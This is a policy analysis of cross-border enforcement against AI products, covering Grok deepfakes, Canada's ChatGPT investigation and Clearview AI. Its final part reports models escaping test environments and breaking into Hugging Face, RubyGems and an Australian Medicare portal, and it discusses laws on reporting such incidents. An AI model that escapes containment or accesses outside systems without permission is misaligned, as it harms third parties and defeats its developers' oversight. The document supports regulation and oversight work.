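X and xAI promised Canada audit reports that may also help regulators elsewhere. An authority in Peru, for example, could use their statistics in its own case against Grok without having to test the product. This would help small countries most, because their authorities have few investigators. So far, though, hardly any regulator seems to have relied on another country's findings about Grok.

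### From a press release to a binding decision

The table ranks the ways of relying on foreign work from weak to strong.

| Form of reliance | What it saves a small authority | What the authority must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Mention in a press release | Explaining to the public why the product is a concern | Everything |
| Persuasive argument | Legal research, and some of the risk of being first | All the facts, and that the argument fits its own law |
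| Evidence | Some of the fact-finding, such as getting documents from the company | That the facts hold for its own residents and break its own law |
| Joint investigation with separate decisions | A share of the interviews, testing and technical staff | A breach of its own law |
| Binding result | Almost the whole case | Usually nothing about the breach itself |

IDPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, repeats Ireland's announcement of its Grok inquiry almost word for word. The notice publicised the case in Malta but added nothing to it. The one difference is that the Maltese notice refers to images made "via the @Grok account", while Ireland's Data Protection Commission refers more generally to Grok's functions within X, which would include the chatbot. If Ireland corrected its text after publication,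 Malta's copy still has the narrower wording.

A court can find a foreign argument persuasive even when it has no duty to follow it. In 2023 a British tribunal was deciding whether European-style privacy law applied to Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company. The tribunal considered guidance from the European Data Protection Board, although Britain had left the EU, according to Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI*.

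Using a foreign finding as evidence is a stronger form of reliance, because the authority then has less to prove itself. Under an explicit rule in EU competition law, if a customer sues a cartel member for damages, a final decision by another member state's competition authority counts as at least prima facie evidence of the infringement, meaning it is enough unless the company can rebut it. A privacy regulator in Peru has no such rule for using a Canadian finding about Grok.

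Ireland's inquiry into X could produce a decision that binds regulators in other countries. Under the GDPR, the Irish regulator must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If none objects, the decision binds them all. If Ireland rejects an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute. A decision against X would then apply in Malta without Malta's regulator having investigated. But the inquiry concerns only X's Irish company, so a decision against it would not automatically settle what xAI must do about its separate app.

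### Follow-on prosecution

In anti-bribery law, prosecutors in one country often build a case on a settlement reached in another. The American lawyers Andrew Boutros and Markus Funk called these "carbon copy" prosecutions. A company that settles with the US Justice Department usually accepts a written statement of facts and promises not to contradict it, so a prosecutor abroad can start from the company's own admissions.

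Nigeria relied on findings from the United States, where KBR, an American engineering company, pleaded guilty in 2009 to bribing Nigerian officials. Nigeria brought its own charges the following year, and KBR's former parent company, Halliburton, agreed to pay $35 million to end them. KBR and Halliburton had already agreed to pay American authorities $579 million. Nigeria also had an advantage beyond the American evidence, since Halliburton had an office and staff in Lagos.

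British Columbia's privacy commissioner used commitments Clearview had made in Illinois to find out what the company was technically able to do, which didn't depend on whether the two places had the same law. In an Illinois lawsuit, Clearview had agreed to stop collecting the facial data of the state's residents and to keep its clients from searching for them. The commissioner asked whether it could do the same for people in British Columbia. Clearview said it could not but didn't explain why, Canadian Lawyer reported.

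xAI says it has disabled nudification for users in Minnesota. A regulator in Peru could likewise ask the company why it can't do the same for users there.

Canada's Grok case is a weaker basis for a follow-on case than a bribery settlement would be. X and xAI gave the commissioner a lot of information, but they disagreed with his conclusions and didn't agree to a statement of facts, so they can dispute the same points again in another country.

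### What Canada found about Grok

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes, and whether a reasonable person would think it appropriate to use personal information for an image generator that could make such deepfakes.

The evidence came from the companies' written answers and from public sources. In describing his methods, the commissioner doesn't mention any tests of Grok by his own staff. X said that, after reports from users in Canada, it had removed 126 posts with child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent by 6 March. For the worldwide scale, the commissioner quoted press reports and estimates from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics, but took no position on the exact number. He concluded that the images existed, partly because the companies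 didn't deny it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated the figure of 3 million images from a sample of 20,000, so an authority that cited Canada for it would be relying on the Center's estimate. If several regulators did this, that one estimate could look like several official findings.

#### Consent and appropriateness

The commissioner reasoned that X and xAI needed express consent because sexualised deepfakes are sensitive, can do serious harm, and are not a use anyone expects when posting a holiday photograph. The companies had no process for getting that consent. They argued that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate, often for personal or artistic purposes. The commissioner rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business.

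To judge appropriateness, he weighed how sensitive the information was, whether the companies had a genuine business need, whether they could have met it in a less invasive way at similar cost, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy. He accepted that they had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not in offering one that undressed people without consent. With strong safeguards before the launch, they could probably have offered the tool without most of the harm.

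Other regulators may find the facts about the companies' risk assessments most useful. X had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, an earlier image model, but didn't add its successor, Grok Imagine, to that assessment until March 2026. xAI never separately assessed the Grok account that posts pictures in public, and it rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. These facts are directly relevant to Ireland's inquiry, but the Irish regulator would still need documents from X's Irish company, which may have made assessments that Canada's regulator didn't see.

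#### The recommendations

The commissioner made five recommendations:

- suspend Grok Imagine on all the companies' products until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient
- set up a formal process within six months for anticipating privacy problems in new products
- provide an independent audit of all three versions of Grok every year until the problem is fully resolved
- show within six months that they regularly look for deepfakes that get past the safeguards
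- report within three months on better warnings to users and better systems for reporting and assessing problems

X and xAI accepted all of these except the suspension, which they considered unwarranted because of their new safeguards. They also promised quarterly reports with statistics.

Canada's privacy commissioner has no power to issue orders or fines, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledges in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that he would have to go to court to force a suspension. Dufresne (2026) used the case to ask for both powers in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*. A foreign regulator that can fine companies might therefore be able to do more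 with the Canadian findings than the Canadian commissioner can.

#### The footnotes

None of the conclusions in the commissioner's report depends on a foreign regulator's findings. The footnoted text never mentions any, though a footnote may cite one in support. Four of the report's 22 footnotes accompany press and nonprofit estimates of how many images Grok made. Others accompany definitions, company details, a Canadian court ruling on jurisdiction, and the office's own earlier finding that pornographic websites must check the consent of everyone shown.

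Canada's regulator had at least one foreign ruling to draw on. Eleven weeks earlier, the Amsterdam court had rejected the companies' defence that the user makes the picture. The two authorities probably reached similar conclusions because the companies made that argument to both, so the similarity isn't evidence that Canada followed the Netherlands.

The commissioner borrowed from a report on ChatGPT that his own office had helped publish five weeks earlier. His explanation of why Canadian law applies to a company without an office in Canada repeats whole sentences from that report.

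No decision from 2026 is publicly known to cite either the Canadian findings on Grok or the Amsterdam order. Both are recent, and the regulators most likely to cite them, in Dublin, Brussels and London, haven't finished their own cases.

### Canada's ChatGPT investigation

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened a case against OpenAI over ChatGPT in April 2023, and in May replaced it with a joint investigation with the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators published their findings three years later in *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, 2026).

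The four offices did much more fact-finding than the federal office did on Grok. They interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco, online and in Canada. They tested ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. They used press articles and outside studies for context but not as evidence for their findings. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems.

The investigators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information from the internet, without valid consent, to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. Some of it came from social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health, their politics and other people's children.

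The offices cited the EDPB twice in their analysis of the training data. They noted that their finding on the amount of personal information matched what some other authorities had found, and that the EDPB had considered similar factors in judging whether the collection was proportionate. Both citations support conclusions the offices had reached from their own evidence. OpenAI also used foreign decisions, pointing out that authorities around the world had reached "a range of outcomes".

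These citations lead back to Italy. The first, in a footnote, is to the report of the ChatGPT taskforce that the EDPB set up after the Garante's emergency order. Italy's action therefore contributed something to a Canadian decision three years later.

#### One set of facts and four outcomes

The offices agreed on what OpenAI had done but not on whether it had fixed the problems. OpenAI told them that it now used a filter to mask information about private individuals before training. The federal commissioner accepted that the filter and OpenAI's other promises would allow the company to rely on implied consent in future, and treated the complaint as conditionally resolved.

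*Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (Scassa, 2026) explains that British Columbia and Alberta could not do the same because their laws are worded differently and OpenAI's practices didn't meet their conditions for implied consent. Quebec found OpenAI largely non-compliant, but drew no conclusion on whether ChatGPT's statements about people were accurate enough, because its law on accuracy differs too much from the others (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026).

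The joint investigation of OpenAI saved the provinces most of the work of gathering facts, but it couldn't give them a common result. The provincial offices can also issue binding orders, which the federal office can't. Quebec's office said it would consider OpenAI's response before deciding whether to take further action.

OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by the time Canadian privacy regulators released their findings on ChatGPT. It also agreed to report quarterly, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Canadian Privacy Regulators' Joint Investigation into ChatGPT Released* (2026).

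### Clearview AI, the longest record

Clearview copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. Canadian federal and provincial privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation the next month (Torys, *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software to comply with provincial*, 2025). The British and Australian regulators opened their own joint investigation in July and later reached separate decisions.

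| Authority | Result | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, four offices | Unlawful (February 2021); provincial orders followed in December | None |
| Australia | Unlawful; ordered to stop and delete (2021) | None |
| France | Ordered to stop and delete (December 2021) | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Italy | Unlawful (February 2022) | €20 million |
| Britain | Ordered to stop and delete (May 2022) | £7.5 million |
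| Greece | Unlawful (July 2022) | €20 million |
| Austria | Unlawful for one complainant (2023) | None |
| Netherlands | Unlawful (September 2024) | €30.5 million |

Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists the French, Italian and Greek decisions. Austria ordered Clearview to delete one person's data and appoint a representative in the EU, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. The Dutch authority considered holding Clearview's directors personally responsible (Feiner, *Dutch regulator slaps Clearview AI with $33 million fine*).

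Much of this agreement has an explanation other than reliance on foreign findings. In May 2021 Privacy International and its partners filed complaints against Clearview in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. The authorities were answering similar complaints about the same database under almost identical laws, so they would probably have reached similar results without reading each other's decisions. Campaigners took the case to several countries, and they were not bound by the confidentiality rules that apply to regulators.

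Clearview also had no establishment in the EU, so no lead authority could make a decision that bound the others. Each country had to prove and punish the violation itself. Without an EU establishment, Clearview was exposed to several fines instead of one, but the authorities had nothing in Europe to seize.

#### What Clearview paid

The EU fines total almost €96 million, and Clearview is not publicly known to have paid any of it. More than three years after Italy imposed its fine, Garante commissioner Guido Scorza said he was still working with American authorities to notify the company of it. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reported in 2025 that the fine was unpaid and Italians' data was still on Clearview's servers. Australia's regulator decided in 2024 to spend no more money on pursuing the company.

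Americans who sued Clearview at home may do better. They won a 23 percent stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million, but will be paid only if Clearview sells shares to the public or goes into liquidation (Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine*).

A regulator that relies on a finding made abroad needs fewer resources to bring its case, but the company is no more likely to bear the penalty. Clearview had stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020, before the Canadian regulators issued their findings, so they could no longer threaten it with the loss of that market.

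#### The latest rulings

Courts have mostly agreed that a country's privacy law can apply to Clearview even though the company is based elsewhere. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview to stop collecting residents' data and make its best efforts to delete what it had. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia, the province's highest court, upheld the order in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). The judges reasoned that if they accepted Clearview's argument, any company gathering personal information with a global search engine "would be immune from domestic privacy laws" (The Canadian Press' *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (2026)).

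In April, Clearview asked Canada's top court for permission to appeal, and both sides had filed their arguments by early June (Supreme Court of Canada's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*, 2026). An Alberta court also accepted that the province had jurisdiction, but struck down part of the province's rules on publicly available information because they restricted freedom of expression too much. Clearview has also challenged Quebec's order (Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*).

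The British tribunal that considered the EDPB's guidance in 2023 overturned the fine against Clearview because it thought the company's work for foreign police put it outside the law's scope. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and accepted three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal. Clearview received permission to appeal again in December (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)).

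The Clearview rulings helped regulators in later Canadian cases. The four offices cited the British Columbia and Alberta judgments when OpenAI challenged their jurisdiction over ChatGPT. Quebec's office cited another Clearview case for the idea that an invasion of privacy happens where the person lives. The Amsterdam judge reasoned similarly about undressed pictures of Dutch residents.

### Whether regulators should borrow findings

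A regulator that relies on a foreign finding can also repeat its mistakes. A regulator that followed the British tribunal in 2023 would have dropped its case against Clearview on reasoning that a higher tribunal rejected two years later. One that relied on Italy's decision to fine OpenAI €15 million would have lost that support in March 2026, when the court in Rome annulled the decision. The annulment did not affect Canada's ChatGPT findings, published seven weeks later, because the Canadian offices had gathered their own evidence.

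A company's figures can also seem more authoritative when regulators repeat them. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that its new filter found 98 to 99 percent of the personal information in a public test set. OpenAI ran that test itself, on artificial text, after tuning the filter on a small part of the same set. If a foreign regulator cited this as a Canadian finding, the result would sound more independent than it is.

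The other objection is that laws differ. If four offices in one country can't agree on what the same facts mean for ChatGPT, an Indonesian regulator can hardly adopt a Canadian conclusion. Indonesia's ministry, for example, doesn't need to know whether anybody consented, because its rules prohibit the content itself.

Supporters of borrowing findings can reply that a regulator should adopt the facts found abroad but not the legal conclusions. Clearview fits this approach well because it had one database, and the main disputes have been about which laws applied to it. The Canadian ChatGPT investigation also fits, because the offices shared the facts without difficulty but disagreed over the law.

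This reply is mostly right, but regulators can reuse some facts much more easily than others. Companies change chatbots every few months, so a test of how one behaves soon goes out of date, as the ChatGPT findings did. Because of geoblocks, a test in Toronto also may not show how the product behaves in Lima. Facts about what a company knew and did at a particular time don't go out of date or vary by country. Canada's finding that xAI never separately assessed the Grok account will still be true in five years, and it is equally relevant wherever the law requires a company to consider risks in advance.

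These are also the facts a small authority would find hardest to get by itself. Anybody can test a chatbot, but X might not send its risk assessments to a country that can't fine it.

### A citation count

Researchers could measure reliance by collecting every published decision against an AI product since 2020 and listing, for each, the earlier foreign decisions about the same product. They would record how many of these each authority cited and whether it used them as background, argument, evidence or a binding result. Canada's Grok report would count as a case where the commissioner could have cited the Amsterdam order but didn't discuss it.

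Knowing which regulators cite which would help to distinguish between the three views of who holds power. If large regulators lead, small authorities should cite them far more often than they cite small authorities. If small states can influence how enforcement spreads, large authorities should cite early decisions like Italy's, and rely on them for more than background. If the company's home country matters most, regulators everywhere should rely heavily on American settlements and court documents, as British Columbia did with material from Illinois.

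Some authorities rarely cite anything, so researchers should compare how often each authority cites foreign findings with how often it cites its own earlier decisions. They should also search for shared passages, which could reveal unacknowledged borrowing. About 100 decisions would be enough to tell whether regulators use foreign findings as evidence in roughly 5 percent of cases or 20 percent. There may not yet be that many decisions about chatbots and image generators, so the sample would probably have to include decisions about face recognition.

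For each citation, two readers should independently judge whether the decision would still stand without it. Canada's findings on ChatGPT would stand without their two references to the European Data Protection Board.

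## Does enforcement spread when the danger comes before release?

Indonesia could at least partly protect its people from Grok by blocking it. A block would not have protected anyone from the containment failures of 2026, in which AI models attacked outside computers while their developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Such attacks can harm people and organisations that don't use the company's products.

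When the danger comes before release, one of Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect helps enforcement spread and another hinders it. Containment is very hard to divide by country, because a test environment that keeps a model away from Australian computers will usually keep it away from everyone else's. A regulator that gets a developer to test more safely therefore protects the whole world, and the developer can't avoid the requirement by blocking users in that regulator's country. But a developer can move its tests abroad, which it can't do with a chatbot's users.

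The earlier worked example, with its invented figures, shows how this weakens a small state's threat. Leaving one small state cost the company 3 and the fix cost 12, so five such states acting together could get the fix. Suppose safer testing costs 60, mostly because it delays new models. The company would then give way only if at least 21 small states made the same threat. Each would have to be willing to lose a chatbot that works well in order to change what happens in a laboratory abroad.

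### California's suit against OpenAI

California has gone furthest. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and that the way it tested them made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but didn't say in that statement how many of the 80 had a victim outside OpenAI. The company says it has improved safety since the summer.

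California accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and of being a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so it resembles the consumer cases against Grok's makers. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, and Californian local governments have brought nuisance claims against makers of lead paint. A nuisance claim doesn't require a sale, so it could also cover a test of a model that nobody can buy.

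If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests. Minnesota got its own version of Grok, but OpenAI could hardly run a separate, safer test programme for California, so the order would probably help people everywhere. That would fit the view that authorities in a company's home country have the most power over its product.

The federal government has also obtained promises about development. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Fischer and Presta count the accord as self-governance, so it is much weaker than a court order.

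Nothing public suggests that a foreign regulator prompted Bonta to sue. OpenAI had disclosed the attack in July and later published a technical report on it, so every authority could react to the same information. California's case may still help other authorities bring theirs if it uncovers OpenAI's internal documents. Australia or Ireland could then use documents they have no power to demand.

### What the European Commission has asked

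The European Commission moved earlier but more gently. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Since 2 August the office has been able to demand access to a model and to ask a company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

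By 21 September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

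Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of the Euronews article, says the two companies had volunteered documents about the incidents and the AI Office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient. It's unclear whether these requests were the letters Virkkunen had described or a second set. If they were the same letters, the Commission was questioning much of the industry, not just these two companies.

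*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisation based in the EU. The answer could affect its case, because the AI Act is concerned with serious risks "at Union level". It is unclear whether Hugging Face, the best-known victim, counts as based in the EU, because it has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris.

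Timing may be another difficulty. Developers of these models had duties under the AI Act from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine them until 2 August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face happened before then, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for something it did in July would be retroactive.

Google's case is a rough comparison. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, but the reports of planned EU investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Publicity may explain some of the difference, but so may the facts of the incidents. Google could also well have received one of the general requests.

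The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Either number is small for checking the tests of every leading developer.

### The research exemption

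The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. On a plain reading, this gives the Commission little authority over a model that escapes from a laboratory, and a power to recall products is not much use before the company has released one. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market.

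The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It says that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. The Act's wording gives this reading some support, since it requires developers to consider risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

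The two positions can be partly reconciled. When a developer puts a model on sale in Europe, the Commission can ask how it managed the risks while building that model, and can treat poor containment as a failure to manage them. Similarly, people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A model that is never released probably stays within the exemption. The exemption would be much harder to invoke if the developer had been testing a model it already sold in Europe.

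The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An escape that nobody intended doesn't fit that definition well, even though a model that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world.

The EU's market still gives the Commission leverage over how AI models are developed, but with a delay. OpenAI and Anthropic want to sell their next models in Europe, and the Commission can make that harder if a developer tested its models carelessly. This threat is weak against a company that keeps its most dangerous models for its own use.

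Another weakness, according to Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, is that a company can answer that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He suggests checking whether companies keep their promises under the EU's AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The code commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. He also thinks regulators should spell out the measures they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem. Such a restriction would be a firm-wide fix from the start, because the company has one model in testing and every country is exposed to it.

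### Who has to be told

Anybody with an account on X could see what Grok was doing, but regulators can't see inside a developer's tests and usually learn about an escape from the developer or the victim. Reporting laws therefore matter more here than in the earlier cases, because they could determine whether other authorities find out about an escape at all.

| Law | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
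| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has begun to happen. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it. A developer might not have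 to report to any of the three states even if its model broke into a dozen companies.

The EU's definition is also open to dispute. It covers death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Fischer and Presta think it arguably leaves out the attack on Hugging Face. Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

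OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it did not file a report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages to programmers. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. The AI Office knew about the May incident anyway and was in contact with the company, but a small country's regulator might not have heard about it.

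### Australia, a small state with a victim

In June an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, which it did by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Australia probably supplies only a minor share of OpenAI's revenue.

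Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that part of the delay occurred in Canberra.

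On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Recommendation 3 says that Australia should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)), which is less firm than the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The plan for an AI safety regulator is more definite (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)), and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the government also wants "significant penalties".

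None of this is an enforcement action against OpenAI. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* considered whether the Australian government was prepared for such risks. It did not examine whether the company had broken the law. Australia is not publicly known to have opened a formal case against OpenAI, although an agent got into an Australian government website. No other small state is known to have opened one over the containment failures either. There may be unannounced police or regulatory inquiries, but nothing like January's series of blocks has happened.

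### What a small state can use

A small state has several other ways to press a developer, and Australia has most of them.

- **Market access.** A government can refuse to let a company sell its chatbot until it tests more safely. As the worked example suggests, this is a weak threat when one small state makes it alone.
- **Procurement.** A government is also a customer. It can write into its contracts that a supplier must contain its tests and report any escape within days. This needs no new law, and the promise applies wherever the company does its testing. The company can always decline the contract, though, and a small government's contracts may not be worth much to it.
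- **Data centres.** AI companies need land, electricity and planning permission. In December 2025 OpenAI and the operator NextDC announced plans for a A$7 billion site in Sydney, and the breach has brought more scrutiny of data-centre approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). A government could attach safety conditions to these approvals. But countries compete for the investment, which gives them the same reason for leniency that Ireland has as a host state.
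- **Victims on its soil.** A country whose own computers a model has attacked has evidence and a strong claim to jurisdiction.
- **A seat among the AI safety institutes.** These are government bodies that test advanced models, and they can give a small country technical knowledge that it couldn't afford alone.

Having a victim is probably the most useful of these, but existing criminal law often doesn't fit. The main American hacking statute, for example, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. The Australian review recommended exploring options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Under such a law, prosecutors typically don't have to prove that anybody at the company wanted the crime to happen, and the company has to show that it took reasonable precautions.

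Such an offence could protect Australian computers wherever OpenAI runs its tests, just as the Amsterdam order on Grok protects people who live in the Netherlands wherever xAI makes the picture. OpenAI can't tell in advance which country an escaped model will attack, so the only reliable way to obey would be to contain all its tests. Australia would still have to collect the penalty, which European authorities are not known to have managed with Clearview. But a company with a share in a large Australian data centre would have much more to lose than Clearview.

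The institutes have limited power over models still in development, because they usually need the developer's permission to examine one and their international network can't order anyone to grant it. The network was founded in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, Australia, the United States, Britain and the EU. When it began, American, British and Singaporean experts jointly tested an open model from Meta. They didn't need Meta's permission because the model was already public.

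### Whether small and middle powers should act together

Gal's argument for joint action by small states applies well to AI developers. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued more broadly at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers which negotiate one at a time with a great power compete to be the most accommodating. Data centres carry the same danger, since a developer that dislikes Australia's conditions can ask what Malaysia would offer.

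Pooling would also save on staff. Few small countries could build even a 36-person evaluation unit, but ten countries could share one.

The main reason to doubt that enforcement will spread is that small states may leave the work to others, as Gal found with international cartels. They have even more reason to do so with containment. If twenty countries get OpenAI to test more safely, the twenty-first is just as safe, without risking its access to ChatGPT or a quarrel with Washington. A coalition could address this by offering members something outsiders don't get, such as early access to incident reports.

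Members may also want different things. One country may care most about its hospitals, another about attracting investment, and a third may think testing should stop altogether. A demand they can all accept might be too vague for a regulator to enforce.

Britain has proposed the most prominent agreement so far. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

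The Compact differs from Gal's coalition because the G20 includes the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are. This could help, because a promise from the United States about testing would bind more of the industry than a promise from twenty small states. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could weaken the text or refuse it. Australia and Indonesia have seats, while Malaysia, the Philippines and Kenya don't have their own. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain would be asking other countries to accept duties it hasn't yet imposed at home.

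The disclosure part would probably help small states most, provided it had a deadline and a broad definition of what must be reported. A developer could file one report with any participating authority, which would pass it within a day to every country with an affected organisation. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if nobody was hurt. Authorities could then open cases at about the same time with the same basic facts, and a small state would no longer depend on an email reaching the right inbox.

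Joint evaluations would go further, because they could prevent an escape. Several institutes would inspect a developer's containment before the developer began testing a powerful new model, and members would agree not to buy the model if the developer refused the inspection. Small states would contribute their procurement budgets and some staff, while Britain and the EU could supply much of the expertise. Developers might accept this if one joint inspection replaced a dozen national ones.
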